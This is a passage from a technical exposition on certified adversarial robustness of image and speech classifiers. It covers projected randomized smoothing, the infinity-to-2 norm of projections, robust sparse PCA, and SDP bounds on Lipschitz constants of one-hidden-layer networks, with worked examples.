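| Green | 17.51 | 17.33 | 14.14 | 32 |
| Blue | 17.39 | 17.37 | 14.14 | 32 |
| Combined | 30.22 | 29.97 | 24.49 | 55.43 |

The combined projection treats the channels separately, so the squared length of its output is the sum of the squared lengths for the three channels. An attacker can choose the worst perturbation of each channel independently. The squared norms therefore add:

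‖Π‖²∞→2 = 17.45² + 17.51² + 17.39² ≈ 913.5,

whose square root is 30.22. At a given ℓ2 radius, the ℓ∞ radius grows by a factor of 55.43/30.22 ≈ 1.83. The ℓ2 radius of 0.5 now gives 0.0165 instead of 0.0090.

The combined rank is 600, so the norm is at least √600 ≈ 24.5, and no projection of this rank could improve the radius by more than a factor of 2.26. A projection that keeps 600 of the DCT coefficients and sets the rest to zero has this minimum norm. The true norm is between 24.5 and the certified bound of 30.22, so the bound is at most 23% too large.

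The base classifier was a ResNet-32, a standard 32-layer image network. Awasthi and colleagues trained it on adversarially perturbed images, following the method of Hadi Salman and colleagues, which served as the baseline. By the noise argument, they could have raised σ by a factor of √(1024/200) ≈ 2.26, but a factor half as large worked best, so the projected networks had 13% more noise than the baseline. The projection barely increased training time, from 21.27 to 21.29 seconds per pass through the data, according to the published version.

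For the ℓ∞ comparison, they divide the baseline's ℓ2 radii by 55.42 and their own by the certified norm. Their curves show clearly higher certified accuracy for the projected networks on both datasets, over a range of training settings. The difference comes from the two networks' different ℓ2 radii as well as the factor of 1.83.

A separate ℓ2 experiment used ordinary PCA projections. Among CIFAR-10 networks that certified at least 35% of images at radius 1.0, the baseline classified about 50% of unperturbed images correctly, and the projected network about 65%. At very small radii the baseline was better, because the projection discards some useful detail.

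The norm improved less for speech. For short frames of audio with 1,200 DCT coefficients, projections of rank 200 had certified norms between 21.3 and 24.4, compared with a √n of 34.6. That would increase the radii by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, but Awasthi and colleagues did not train a classifier on these recordings.

### Why the pixel basis gains nothing

The larger radius limits the change to each DCT coefficient, not to each pixel. Switching between the pixel and DCT bases is a rotation, which preserves Euclidean length, so ℓ2 radii are the same in both. The infinity-to-2 norm isn't preserved, because the cube of permitted perturbations in one basis is rotated relative to the cube in the other.

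In the pixel basis, consider the perturbation that brightens every pixel by the same amount. Let **1** be the vector with every entry equal to 1, and suppose that the projection keeps uniform brightness, so Π**1** = **1**. Then

‖Π‖∞→2 ≥ ‖Π**1**‖₂ = ‖**1**‖₂ = √n.

The norm is also at most √n for any projection, so here it equals √n regardless of rank, and the conversion is no better than the plain one.

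A better proof would not help, because the worst-case classifier that Kumar and colleagues use depends only on the sum of the pixel values. A projection that keeps uniform brightness leaves this sum unchanged, so the certificate still has to cover this classifier.

A projection that keeps a share s of the squared length of **1** has a norm of at least √(sn). Matching the factor of 1.83 in the pixel basis would require s to be at most 0.30, so the projection would have to remove at least 70% of the uniform component (brightness). Some classifiers might tolerate that, but keeping any other cosine pattern limits the radius nearly as much. A cosine pattern scaled to unit length has an ℓ1 norm of at least (2√2/π)√n ≈ 0.90√n if it varies in one direction, and at least 0.90²√n ≈ 0.81√n if it varies in both. By duality, a projection that keeps even one cosine pattern in each channel can therefore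 increase the radius in the pixel basis by a factor of at most 1.23.

In the DCT basis, each of these patterns is a single coordinate, with ℓ1 norm 1. The worst perturbations in this basis change many coefficients at once, and the projection removes much of that change.

### How strong is the case for the DCT basis?

Awasthi and colleagues argue that people will notice a perturbation unless it is small in the DCT basis. To illustrate this, they changed k randomly chosen DCT coefficients of a CIFAR-10 image, keeping the change to each pixel within 0.09. With k = 1, the perturbation is a single cosine pattern that is plainly visible across the image. As k grows, the perturbation becomes harder to see.

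The evidence consists of example images, with no test on viewers, and the perturbations are much larger than those the certificates cover. Even a perturbation spread over all 1,024 coefficients of a channel would change each by about 0.09, more than five times the certified radius of 0.0165 in the example above. With k = 1, the single coefficient changes by roughly 0.09 × 32 ≈ 2.9.

A small change in brightness is a counterexample to the argument at this scale. Raising every pixel of one channel by two of the 255 steps is hard to see, but it changes the flat coefficient by 32 × 2/255 ≈ 0.25, which is 15 times the certified radius. The DCT guarantee alone covers a uniform shift of only 0.13 steps, while the plain conversion of the same ℓ2 certificate covers any change of up to 2.3 steps per pixel, including this brightness change.

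The DCT guarantee does better against perturbations spread over many frequencies. If all 3,072 coefficients change by 0.0165, the certificate still holds, even though the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is 0.92, well beyond the ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The benefit depends on the attacker. An attacker who can alter each pixel by a fixed amount is not limited to equal changes in every DCT coefficient, so the projection does not improve the ℓ∞ guarantee against this attacker.

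### Later work on smoothing in subspaces

Both guarantees follow from one that covers a larger region. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) also projects onto principal components before smoothing, but it describes the certified region directly. If the projected classifier has radius R, the region contains every perturbation δ with ‖Πδ‖₂ ≤ R. This region is a cylinder whose cross-section in the subspace is a ball of radius R, and it extends without limit in the directions that the projection removes.

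On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they report certified volumes many orders of magnitude larger than those of earlier methods, but volume is a poor measure of ℓ∞ robustness. The largest cube that fits inside the cylinder extends R/‖Π‖∞→2 in each coordinate, the same radius that the conversion gives. If the projection preserves uniform changes in brightness, a uniform shift of just over R/√n per pixel moves the image out of the region, however large its volume.

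The extra volume still includes real attacks. Pfrommer and colleagues found that classifiers without the projection were vulnerable to perturbations along directions that contribute nothing to their accuracy, and that the projection makes them harmless. They also explain that a projection needs a proof, because an earlier defence that kept only the largest cosine coefficients had no certificate and adaptive attacks later broke it.

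More recent methods restrict the perturbations instead of projecting the input. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) uses neighbouring data points to estimate a subspace around each input and adds noise only within it. The method keeps its certified accuracy at perturbation sizes where equal noise in all directions makes the classifier useless. Its guarantee covers variations of the kind found in the data, not arbitrary changes to every pixel. The method also needs enough neighbours to estimate the subspace reliably.

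The factor of √n matters even in small subspaces. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a detector of network attacks against changes to the features that an attacker controls directly, with ℓ2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.05 can have an ℓ2 norm of 0.19 to 0.26 in that subspace, so neither radius covers all such perturbations. These norms imply that the subspace contains only about 14 to 27 features.

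*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) found that theorists had studied the dimension problem in depth but few had tried to solve it. Besides reducing the dimension, one can use more information about the base classifier than its class probabilities. Yang and colleagues pointed to an existing algorithm that does this, but it was about 100 times slower than ordinary smoothing. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead derives a new certified radius from the classifier's Lipschitz continuity.

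## Can a data representation be chosen to make the norm small?

Ordinary PCA picks the r-dimensional subspace that loses the least of the data, and it takes no account of how far an attacker can move a point inside that subspace. Awasthi and colleagues (2019) add this second requirement. Let B be a matrix whose m columns are the data points, each with n coordinates. They look for the projection Π that solves

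minimise ‖B − ΠB‖F² subject to rank(Π) ≤ r and ‖Π‖∞→2 ≤ κ.

Without the limit κ, this is PCA. One can also swap the two requirements, fixing the acceptable error and minimising the norm.

For example, suppose data with 101 coordinates vary in only two directions. The variance is 10 along a vector spread evenly over the first 100 coordinates and 9 along the last coordinate. For r = 1, PCA selects the first direction, which captures 53% of the variance and has norm √100 = 10. Setting κ = 1 restricts the choice to a single coordinate, and the last one captures 47% of the variance with norm 1. The representation then captures about five percentage points less variance but is ten times less sensitive to ℓ∞ perturbations.

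### Subspaces of nearly sparse vectors

Recall that the norm of a projection is the largest ℓ1 norm of any unit vector in its subspace.

A unit vector with k non-zero entries has an ℓ1 norm of at most √k, so its squared ℓ1 norm acts as a soft count of the coordinates it uses. The constraint therefore requires every direction in the subspace to be nearly sparse, with a soft count of at most κ², which is 400 coordinates for κ = 20.

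If every vector in an orthonormal basis has an ℓ1 norm of at most κ, the norm of the projection can be as large as √r · κ, but no larger. The earlier example of four flat blocks reaches this bound. The average ℓ1 norm over a basis can also be misleading. If r − 1 basis vectors are very sparse and the last is flat on k coordinates, the average may be small, but the norm of the projection is at least √k.

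For rank one, Π = vvᵀ and the problem becomes

maximise vᵀBBᵀv subject to ‖v‖₂ = 1 and ‖v‖₁ ≤ κ.

This is a form of sparse PCA, which statisticians use to find components that depend on only a few variables. The more common form limits the number of non-zero entries to κ², and the optimal values of the two forms differ by a factor of at most 2. Both are hard to solve, and the best known polynomial-time algorithm can return a variance smaller than the maximum by a factor of order n^(1/3). The small-set expansion hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard it is to find small, poorly connected groups of vertices in a graph, implies that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant factor.

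### An algorithm with a guarantee

Awasthi and colleagues obtain constant factors by measuring the variance lost instead of the variance captured. Let OPT be the smallest error that any permitted projection achieves. For every γ > 0, their polynomial-time algorithm finds a projection Π̂ of rank at most r with

‖Π̂‖∞→2 ≤ √((π/2)(1 + 1/γ)) · κ and ‖B − Π̂B‖F² ≤ (2 + γ) · OPT.

With γ = 1, the norm is at most 1.77κ and the error at most three times the optimum.

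The algorithm first replaces Π with a symmetric matrix P whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most r. The error becomes ‖B‖F² − tr(BBᵀP), which is linear in P. The limit on the norm is NP-hard to check, so the relaxation instead requires a dual certificate, which is a vector y such that diag(y) − P is PSD and Σ yᵢ ≤ (π/2)κ². A single SDP then searches for the subspace and its certificate together. By the π/2 theorem, the best permitted projection has such a certificate, so the relaxation's optimal error is at most OPT.

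The next step turns P back into a projection. The algorithm keeps the eigenvectors of P with eigenvalues of at least γ/(1 + γ) or, if there are more than r of these, the r along which the data vary most. Let Π̂ be the projection onto the kept eigenvectors. Since their eigenvalues are all at least γ/(1 + γ), (1 + 1/γ)P − Π̂ is PSD, and hence so is (1 + 1/γ)diag(y) − Π̂. The vector (1 + 1/γ)y is therefore a dual certificate for Π̂. Its entries add up to at most (π/2)(1 + 1/γ)κ², so the norm is at most the square root of this.

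This step relies on the squared norm, which for a projection equals ‖Π‖∞→1. Adding one PSD matrix to another never lowers the infinity-to-1 norm, but it can lower the infinity-to-2 norm. For example, let J be the 3×3 all-ones matrix. Both J/3 and diag(2, 1, 1) − J/3 are PSD, and the latter has a squared infinity-to-2 norm of at least 6.33 (attained at the sign vector (1, −1, −1)). Adding J/3 to it gives diag(2, 1, 1), whose squared norm is only 6.

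To bound the error, let λᵢ be the i-th eigenvalue of P and wᵢ the variance of the data along its eigenvector. The relaxed solution has error Σ(1 − λᵢ)wᵢ, which is at most OPT. Each eigenvector with an eigenvalue below the threshold has 1 − λᵢ > 1/(1 + γ), so the total variance along these eigenvectors is at most (1 + γ) · OPT. Reducing the remaining eigenvectors to r directions adds at most OPT to the error. Without this reduction, the error is at most (1 + γ) · OPT, but the rank can grow to (1 + 1/γ)r.

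The guarantee is useful only when a good robust subspace exists. If the best one loses 40% of the variance, three times that loss is more than the total variance, so any projection satisfies the bound.

Some loss in κ is unavoidable. Suppose that the data span an r-dimensional subspace exactly, and let Π be the projection onto it. If ‖Π‖∞→2 ≤ κ, then OPT is zero, and an algorithm with any constant-factor guarantee on the error must return Π. If the algorithm also guarantees a norm of at most cκ, it can't return Π when ‖Π‖∞→2 > cκ. Its output would therefore distinguish norms of at most κ from norms above cκ, which is NP-hard for projections when c is below √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. The algorithm's own factor approaches 1.25 only as γ grows, which also increases the permitted error.

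### A faster heuristic

The guarantee relies on the ellipsoid method, a general algorithm for convex problems that takes polynomial time but is very slow in practice. Awasthi and colleagues (2020) therefore replaced it with a heuristic. To find a projection of rank k, it tries several values of r up to k:

1. Take the top r principal components from ordinary PCA.
2. Remove their contribution from the covariance matrix and run a standard sparse PCA routine on the remainder to get k − r more directions.
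3. Combine the two sets into one projection and certify its norm with the multiplicative-weights algorithm.

Among the projections with an acceptable reconstruction error, the heuristic keeps the one with the smallest certified norm. The two sets of directions must be perpendicular, or the sum of their projections will not be a projection. Sparse PCA does not ensure this on its own, and forcing the directions to be perpendicular can make them less sparse.

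Let ‖Π‖₁ be the sum of the absolute values of all the entries of Π. The justification for using sparsity as a guide is the inequality

‖Π‖₁/r ≤ ‖Π‖²∞→2 ≤ ‖Π‖₁,

where r is now the rank of the whole projection. The upper bound holds because xᵀΠx can't exceed ‖Π‖₁ for any sign vector x. For the lower bound, take an orthonormal basis v₁, …, v_r of the subspace. The squared norm is at least ‖vᵢ‖₁² for every i, so it is at least their average. Since Π is the sum of the matrices vᵢvᵢᵀ, whose absolute entries add up to ‖vᵢ‖₁², the triangle inequality shows that this average is at least ‖Π‖₁/r.

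For rank 200, the two bounds on the norm differ by a factor of √200 ≈ 14. Sparsity can guide the search for a representation, but the norm of the resulting representation still needs a certified bound.

Other sparse PCA methods could be used in the second step. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues, 2026) derives one from the same worst-case reasoning. If every input coordinate can change by up to δ, the feature βᵀx can change by up to δ‖β‖₁. The method minimises the worst reconstruction error an adversary can cause by shifting each feature by up to this amount, which produces an ℓ1 penalty on each β.

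With one component, this is equivalent to perturbing the input, but with several, the adversary can shift all the features by their maximum at once, which a single input perturbation often can't do. Because the penalty applies to each component separately, it also doesn't directly limit the largest ℓ1 norm in their span. Vävinggren and colleagues wanted sparse components that need little tuning, and tested them on synthetic and genomic data.

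### Evidence from images and speech

The CIFAR-10 projections described earlier show that real images can have robust subspaces in the DCT basis. The 2020 heuristic lowered the norm per channel from 19–21 to about 17.4, but its reconstruction error was up to 3.45%, compared with less than 1% in 2019.

Awasthi and colleagues used the same heuristic to find the speech projections, running it on Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection. In each of six trials, they drew 1,000 audio files at random and cut them into overlapping frames. The projections lost between 5.0% and 5.6% of the signal. The results table lists between 421,000 and 481,000 frames per trial, but its caption gives roughly 10,000.

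Their certified norms were at most 24.4. Even a single random direction in 1,200 dimensions has an ℓ1 norm of about 27.6, so these subspaces are more robust than random ones. But they keep less of the signal than the image projections, and their norms are a larger share of √n, at 61% to 71% compared with about 54% for the 2020 image projections.

It is harder to tell how much the sparse PCA step contributes. Keeping the 200 DCT coefficients with the most variance would give the minimum norm for this rank, about 14.1, without any optimisation. The 2020 paper does not report the signal lost by this simpler projection or the norm of an ordinary PCA projection of the same rank. The low norms may therefore come more from the DCT basis than from the search for sparse directions.

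Steunou and colleagues compared sparse PCA with ordinary PCA, but they worked with pixels and measured accuracy under attack instead of certifying it. They trained the same small network on 100 to 200 components of either kind, with each sparse component using about 5% of the pixels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they ran a one-step gradient attack that could change each pixel by 0.1. Accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA and stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. When the attack could change each pixel by 0.2, accuracy was near chance with ordinary PCA and around 70% with sparse PCA. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and frogs, sparse PCA also did better against gradient attacks, but it was only slightly better against an attack that used only the network's outputs.

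These results don't imply that the sparse projections had small norms. Five per cent of 784 pixels is about 39, so each component of unit length has an ℓ1 norm of at most 6.3, compared with √784 = 28 for a flat vector. But a hundred such components can cover the image about five times over, and some combination of them may be nearly flat. Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity shortens the columns of the weight matrix and so tightens the bounds. But their formulation gives every row unit length, so the squared column lengths add up to the number of components, however sparse the rows are. The bound from the column lengths falls only if the weights concentrate on fewer pixels.

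### Corrupted training data

So far, the attacker has changed only the inputs to a finished classifier. An attacker could also alter the data used to compute the subspace. Storing that data at low precision has a similar effect, because rounding shifts every coordinate of every point by a small amount.

*Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations* (Awasthi, Chen and Vijayaraghavan, 2020) explains why sparsity helps with a simpler problem, estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution. If an adversary adds δ to each of the n coordinates of every sample, the mean moves by δ√n, and we can't detect the shift however many samples we have. But if we know that only k particular coordinates of the mean can be non-zero, we can ignore the others, and the error falls to δ√k.

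The 2019 paper proves a similar result for PCA on arbitrary data. Suppose that some projection of rank r and norm at most κ loses only a fraction ε of the original data, but we see a version in which every coordinate of every point may have moved by up to δ. Awasthi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a projection Π̂ of rank at most r with norm O(κ) and, for every η > 0,

‖B − Π̂B‖F² ≤ O(ε + η) · ‖B‖F² + O(1/η) · δ²κ²m,

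where B is the original data. For a fixed η, the extra error per point scales with δ²κ², because corruption moves a point's projection onto a robust subspace by at most δκ. The point itself can move by δ√n. With a million coordinates, κ = 4 and δ = 0.05, the corruption of a point of length 1 can be 50 units long, yet its projection onto the subspace is at most 0.2 units long.

The earlier algorithm could fail if run directly on such data, because the corruption may swamp the signal and leave no good low-rank approximation. The new algorithm therefore first moves every entry towards zero by δ, and sets entries with magnitude below δ to zero. With δ = 0.05, an entry of 0.30 becomes 0.25 and an entry of 0.03 becomes 0. Among all the datasets that the adversary could have started from, the resulting dataset has the smallest total squared length, so its total squared length is at most that of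 the original data. The good subspace still captures most of this dataset.

An extra error of order δ²κ² per point is unavoidable when δ is small. For data that lie along a single direction, Awasthi and colleagues construct a second dataset within the adversary's reach, whose direction is at least as robust. Projecting the first dataset onto the second direction adds an error of this order, and an algorithm given the corrupted data can't determine which dataset was the original.

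On real images, the benefit is smaller than the million-coordinate example suggests. Reducing the norm from 32 to 20 lets δ be 1.6 times as large for the same δκ, and the theorem's constants are unspecified.

When they use the spectral norm, which measures the error in the worst direction instead of the total error, their efficient algorithm either returns a projection that is provably good for the original data or reports that the input is bad. In the second case, the data have moved substantially or never had a good robust approximation. Whether an efficient algorithm can always return a good projection is an open question. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis with Non-Oblivious Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) uses mixed-integer programming to solve a related rank-one problem, finding the sparse direction with the most variance after the worst perturbation of the samples.

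For Gaussian samples, the norm almost determines how accurately any method can recover the principal subspace. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, with enough samples and a clear gap between the leading eigenvalues and the rest, the squared distance between the estimated and true subspaces is of order √r · κδ. They also prove a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors for every covariance matrix and a wide range of δ. The number of samples required grows as κ⁴ for their efficient algorithm but only as κ² for an exhaustive search. If the planted clique problem (finding a hidden group of fully connected vertices in a random graph) is as hard as researchers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can eliminate this difference, even for a single component.

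## Which norm governs a network with one hidden layer?

A different matrix norm applies when sign vectors represent on/off patterns of hidden units instead of perturbations. In a network with one hidden layer and a single output, the infinity-to-2 norm measures sensitivity to ℓ2 perturbations, and the infinity-to-1 norm measures sensitivity to ℓ∞ perturbations.

### The formal Lipschitz constant

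Let the network be

f(x) = uσ(Wx + b),

with m inputs and n hidden units. Row i of W, written as a column vector wᵢ, holds the weights of hidden unit i. The vector b holds constant offsets, and u is a row of n output weights. The function σ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Hidden unit i is on when wᵢᵀx + bᵢ is positive.

In a classifier, f can be the gap between the scores of two classes, with a separate f for each pair. Then u is the difference between the two classes' rows of the last weight matrix. The prediction stays the same as long as no perturbation closes the gap between the winning class and any other class, so the factor √2 from the margin rule is not needed.

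While no unit switches on or off, f is linear, and its gradient is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the units that are on. Let y be the vector with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off, and let A = Wᵀdiag(u), the matrix with columns uᵢwᵢ. Then

∇f(x) = Ay.

A perturbation δ changes f by the average of ∇fᵀδ along the straight line from x to x + δ. If δ has ℓ2 norm ε, the change is at most ε times the largest ‖∇f‖₂. If δ has ℓ∞ norm ε, it is at most ε times the largest ‖∇f‖₁, because the worst δ copies the signs of the gradient. The formal Lipschitz constant takes the maximum over all patterns of zeros and ones:

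L₂ = max ‖Ay‖₂ for ℓ2 perturbations, and L∞ = max ‖Ay‖₁ for ℓ∞ perturbations.

Wang and colleagues call the constant formal because it treats the hidden units as if they switched on and off independently, although some on/off patterns may never occur. For example, σ(x) − σ(−x) equals x, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Both columns of A equal 1, so the formal constant is 2, but no input turns both units on. The ratio of the formal constant to the true one can be infinite. Two identical hidden units with output weights 1 and −1 cancel everywhere, so the true constant is 0, but the formal constant is positive because it includes the pattern in which only one of them is on.

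If the rows of W are linearly independent, Wx + b can take any value, so every pattern occurs for some x. The formal constant is then the exact Lipschitz constant over all real inputs. The rows are usually independent when the network has fewer hidden units than pixels. However, the inputs that produce the worst pattern may look nothing like an image.

The formal constant does not depend on b, which makes it easier to bound than the true one. Wang and colleagues cite a result of Matt Jordan and Alexandros Dimakis that it is NP-hard, for ReLU networks in general, to approximate the true constant for ℓ∞ perturbations even to within a constant factor.

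The argument changes little for other activation functions. If the slope of σ can take any value between 0 and 1, so can the entries of y, but the maximum of ‖Ay‖ is still at a corner, where every entry is 0 or 1, because ‖Ay‖ is convex in y. A sigmoid has slopes between 0 and 1/4, so its formal constant is a quarter of the ReLU value.

### From zeros and ones to signs

The maximum of ‖Ay‖₂ differs from an infinity-to-2 norm only in that the entries of y are 0 or 1 instead of −1 or 1. The norm ‖A‖∞→2 is still an upper bound on L₂, because vectors of zeros and ones have entries between −1 and 1, but it can be twice as large. For example, the function |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x) has A = (1, −1), which gives L₂ = 1 and ‖A‖∞→2 = 2.

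To get an exact match, write y = (t + **1**)/2, where t is a sign vector and **1** is the vector of ones. Then

Ay = ½(At + A**1**).

The fixed term A**1** is still in the way. Wang and colleagues multiply it by one more sign τ and maximise ‖At + τA**1**‖₂ over t and τ together. The extra freedom changes nothing. If the best choice has τ = −1, flipping every sign, including τ, gives a vector of the same length with τ = 1. So if  is the matrix A with one more column, equal to the sum of the others,

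L₂ = ½‖Â‖∞→2.

The earlier relaxation now applies directly:

L₂² ≤ ¼ · max tr(ÂᵀÂX) over all PSD matrices X with Xᵢᵢ ≤ 1.

The π/2 theorem implies that the resulting bound on L₂ is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 times L₂. The matrix X has n + 1 rows regardless of the number of inputs, so it has only 257 rows for a network with 784 inputs and 256 hidden units.

The connection also works in reverse. Take any matrix A with columns aᵢ, and build a network with two hidden units per column, whose weights are aᵢ and −aᵢ. With no offsets and all output weights equal to 1, it computes

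f(x) = Σ|aᵢᵀx| = ‖Aᵀx‖₁.

The true Lipschitz constant of this network for ℓ2 perturbations is ‖Aᵀ‖2→1, which equals ‖A‖∞→2. The 25% hardness barrier of Briët and colleagues therefore also applies to the Lipschitz constants of networks with one hidden layer.

### LipSDP is the dual program

In 2019, Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues derived a bound for ℓ2 perturbations using LipSDP, a method that looks quite different. It follows a change δ in the input through the network without considering on/off patterns, using only the fact that the slope of the ReLU lies between 0 and 1.

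Let hᵢ be the resulting change in the output of hidden unit i. The input to that unit changes by wᵢᵀδ, so hᵢ lies between 0 and wᵢᵀδ. One quadratic inequality expresses this:

hᵢ(wᵢᵀδ − hᵢ) ≥ 0.

The network's output changes by uh. LipSDP attaches a multiplier μᵢ ≥ 0 to each of these constraints and finds the smallest ζ for which some choice of multipliers satisfies

ζ‖δ‖₂² − (uh)² ≥ 2 Σ μᵢhᵢ(wᵢᵀδ − hᵢ) for all vectors δ and h.

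The right-hand side is non-negative for any change that the network can produce, so |uh| ≤ √ζ · ‖δ‖₂, and √ζ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The condition requires a quadratic form in δ and h to be non-negative everywhere, so the problem is an SDP.

Wang and colleagues recognised LipSDP as the dual of the relaxation for L₂. To see why, start from a dual certificate for Â. Its weights are p₁, …, pₙ for the hidden units and p₀ for the added sign (the letter y now stands for the pattern). They must satisfy

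Σ pᵢtᵢ² + p₀τ² ≥ ‖At + τA**1**‖₂² for all real t and τ,

and they certify that L₂² is at most ζ = ¼(p₀ + p₁ + … + pₙ). Substituting tᵢ = 2yᵢ − τ and dividing by 4 gives

ζτ² − ‖Ay‖₂² ≥ Σ pᵢyᵢ(τ − yᵢ).

This has the same form as the LipSDP condition. When τ = 1, the constraint associated with pᵢ is yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) ≥ 0, which restricts yᵢ to the range from 0 to 1.

To turn one condition into the other, eliminate δ from the first and τ from the second. Each is hardest to satisfy at a particular value, δ = Σ μᵢhᵢwᵢ/ζ in the first case and τ = Σ pᵢyᵢ/(2ζ) in the second. Inserting these values leaves

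2 Σ μᵢhᵢ² ≥ (uh)² + ‖Σ μᵢhᵢwᵢ‖₂²/ζ

for LipSDP, and

Σ pᵢyᵢ² ≥ (Σ pᵢyᵢ)²/(4ζ) + ‖Σ yᵢuᵢwᵢ‖₂²

for the dual certificate. Now set pᵢ = 2ζuᵢ²/μᵢ and yᵢ = μᵢhᵢ/(√ζ · uᵢ). Each term of the second inequality becomes the corresponding term of the first. (Hidden units with uᵢ = 0 or wᵢ = 0 have no effect on f's gradient, so we can drop them beforehand.) Every LipSDP solution is thus a dual certificate in other variables, with the same ζ, and the √(π/2) guarantee holds for LipSDP too.

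Wang and colleagues found that the two programs gave identical values at all five network sizes they tested, from 8 to 256 hidden units. At 256 units, the program with a 257-row matrix took 4 seconds, while LipSDP took 758 seconds. The LipSDP matrix has 1,040 rows, one for each pixel and each hidden unit.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more precise variant, but Patricia Pauli and colleagues later showed that it can underestimate the true constant. The duality applies to the valid version.

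### Measuring the perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm

The added sign works in the same way when the gradient is measured by its ℓ1 norm, so

L∞ = ½‖Â‖∞→1 = ½ · max sᵀ(At + τA**1**) over signs s, t and τ.

The problem now has two sets of signs, s for the direction in which to push each pixel and t for which hidden units are on. The SDP replaces each sign, and τ, with a unit vector, which gives a matrix with m + n + 1 rows.

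In this objective, a pixel's vector appears only in products with the vectors for hidden units or for τ. The matrix of the quadratic form therefore has zeros on its diagonal and cannot be PSD unless it is zero. The π/2 theorem does not apply, and the Grothendieck constant, which is larger, replaces π/2.

One could avoid the infinity-to-1 norm by handling the two layers separately. The ReLU never increases distances, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε changes f by at most ε · ‖u‖₂ · ‖W‖∞→2. But the infinity-to-1 SDP is at least as good on every network, even when the product uses the SDP bound on ‖W‖∞→2. To see this, let dⱼ be the unit vector for pixel j, and let gᵢ be the average of the vectors for hidden unit i and τ, which has length at most 1. Half the SDP objective is then

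Σᵢ uᵢ gᵢ · (Σⱼ Wᵢⱼdⱼ) ≤ ‖u‖₂ · √(Σᵢ ‖Σⱼ Wᵢⱼdⱼ‖₂²),

and the square root is at most the SDP bound on ‖W‖∞→2. The product is looser because it lets the perturbation move the hidden layer in whichever direction gives the longest vector, and then assumes that u points in that direction.

### Two hidden units by hand

Let the rows of W be (3, 0) and (1, −2), and let u = (1, −1). The network is

f(x) = σ(3x₁ + b₁) − σ(x₁ − 2x₂ + b₂),

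and the columns of A are (3, 0) and (−1, 2). There are four patterns:

| Units on | Gradient | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| First | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Second | (−1, 2) | 2.24 | 3 |
| Both | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4 |

So the worst activation pattern depends on the norm. L₂ = 3 is attained where only the first unit is on, and L∞ = 4 where both are. Because the rows of W are linearly independent, these are the exact Lipschitz constants for any offsets b₁ and b₂.

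For ℓ2 perturbations, Â has columns (3, 0), (−1, 2) and (2, 2). The weights 18 and 6 for the hidden units and 12 for the added sign form a dual certificate, because

18t₁² + 6t₂² + 12τ² − ‖At + τA**1**‖₂² = (3t₁ + t₂ − 2τ)²,

which is never negative. The weights add up to 36, so L₂ is at most ½√36 = 3, and the SDP is exact.

The conversion to LipSDP gives ζ = 9, μ₁ = 18/18 = 1 and μ₂ = 18/6 = 3. With these values, the left-hand side of the LipSDP condition minus the right-hand side is

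(3δ₁ − h₁ − h₂)² + (3δ₂ + 2h₂)²,

again a sum of squares. For comparison, multiplying the spectral norms of the two layers gives 3.26 × 1.41 ≈ 4.61, which is 54% too large.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, let v₁, v₂ and v₀ be the unit vectors that replace t₁, t₂ and τ. The best vector for each pixel points in the same direction as the sum it multiplies, so the SDP maximises

‖3v₁ − v₂ + 2v₀‖₂ + ‖2v₂ + 2v₀‖₂.

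The vector v₁ appears only in the first term, where the best choice is parallel to 2v₀ − v₂. This leaves

3 + ‖2v₀ − v₂‖₂ + 2‖v₀ + v₂‖₂.

With signs, the best choice is v₀ = v₂, which gives 3 + 1 + 4 = 8, so L∞ = 4. With vectors, putting v₀ and v₂ at 60 degrees to each other raises the value to 3 + √3 + 2√3 ≈ 8.20, so the SDP bound on L∞ is 4.10, about 2.5% too large.

If f is the gap between two classes and equals 1.2 at some input, the certified ℓ2 radius is 1.2/3 = 0.4. The certified ℓ∞ radius is 1.2/4.10 ≈ 0.293, compared with 0.3 from the exact constant. Handling the layers separately gives ‖u‖₂ · ‖W‖∞→2 = √2 · √18 = 6 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2.

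The ℓ2 program isn't exact for every network with two hidden units. Suppose the two columns of A are unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other. Every pattern except the one with both units off gives a gradient of length 1, so L₂ = 1. Reversing the sign of the third column of Â turns its columns into the three plane vectors from the earlier example, so the SDP bound is ½√4.5 ≈ 1.06. By the 9/8 limit for three columns, no network with two hidden units has a larger ratio of SDP bound to L₂.

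### The Grothendieck constant

The Grothendieck constant K_G is the smallest number K such that, for every real matrix, the infinity-to-1 SDP value is at most K times the infinity-to-1 norm. Grothendieck proved in 1953 that K_G is finite, but its exact value is still unknown. Wang and colleagues showed that the SDP bound on L∞ is at most K_G times L∞.

Upper bounds on K_G come from rounding the SDP's vectors back to signs. The random hyperplane from the π/2 proof gives two signs whose product averages (2/π) arcsin(r), where r is the inner product of the two vectors. The higher-order terms of the arcsine never lower the expected objective when the matrix is PSD, but they can in the infinity-to-1 problem.

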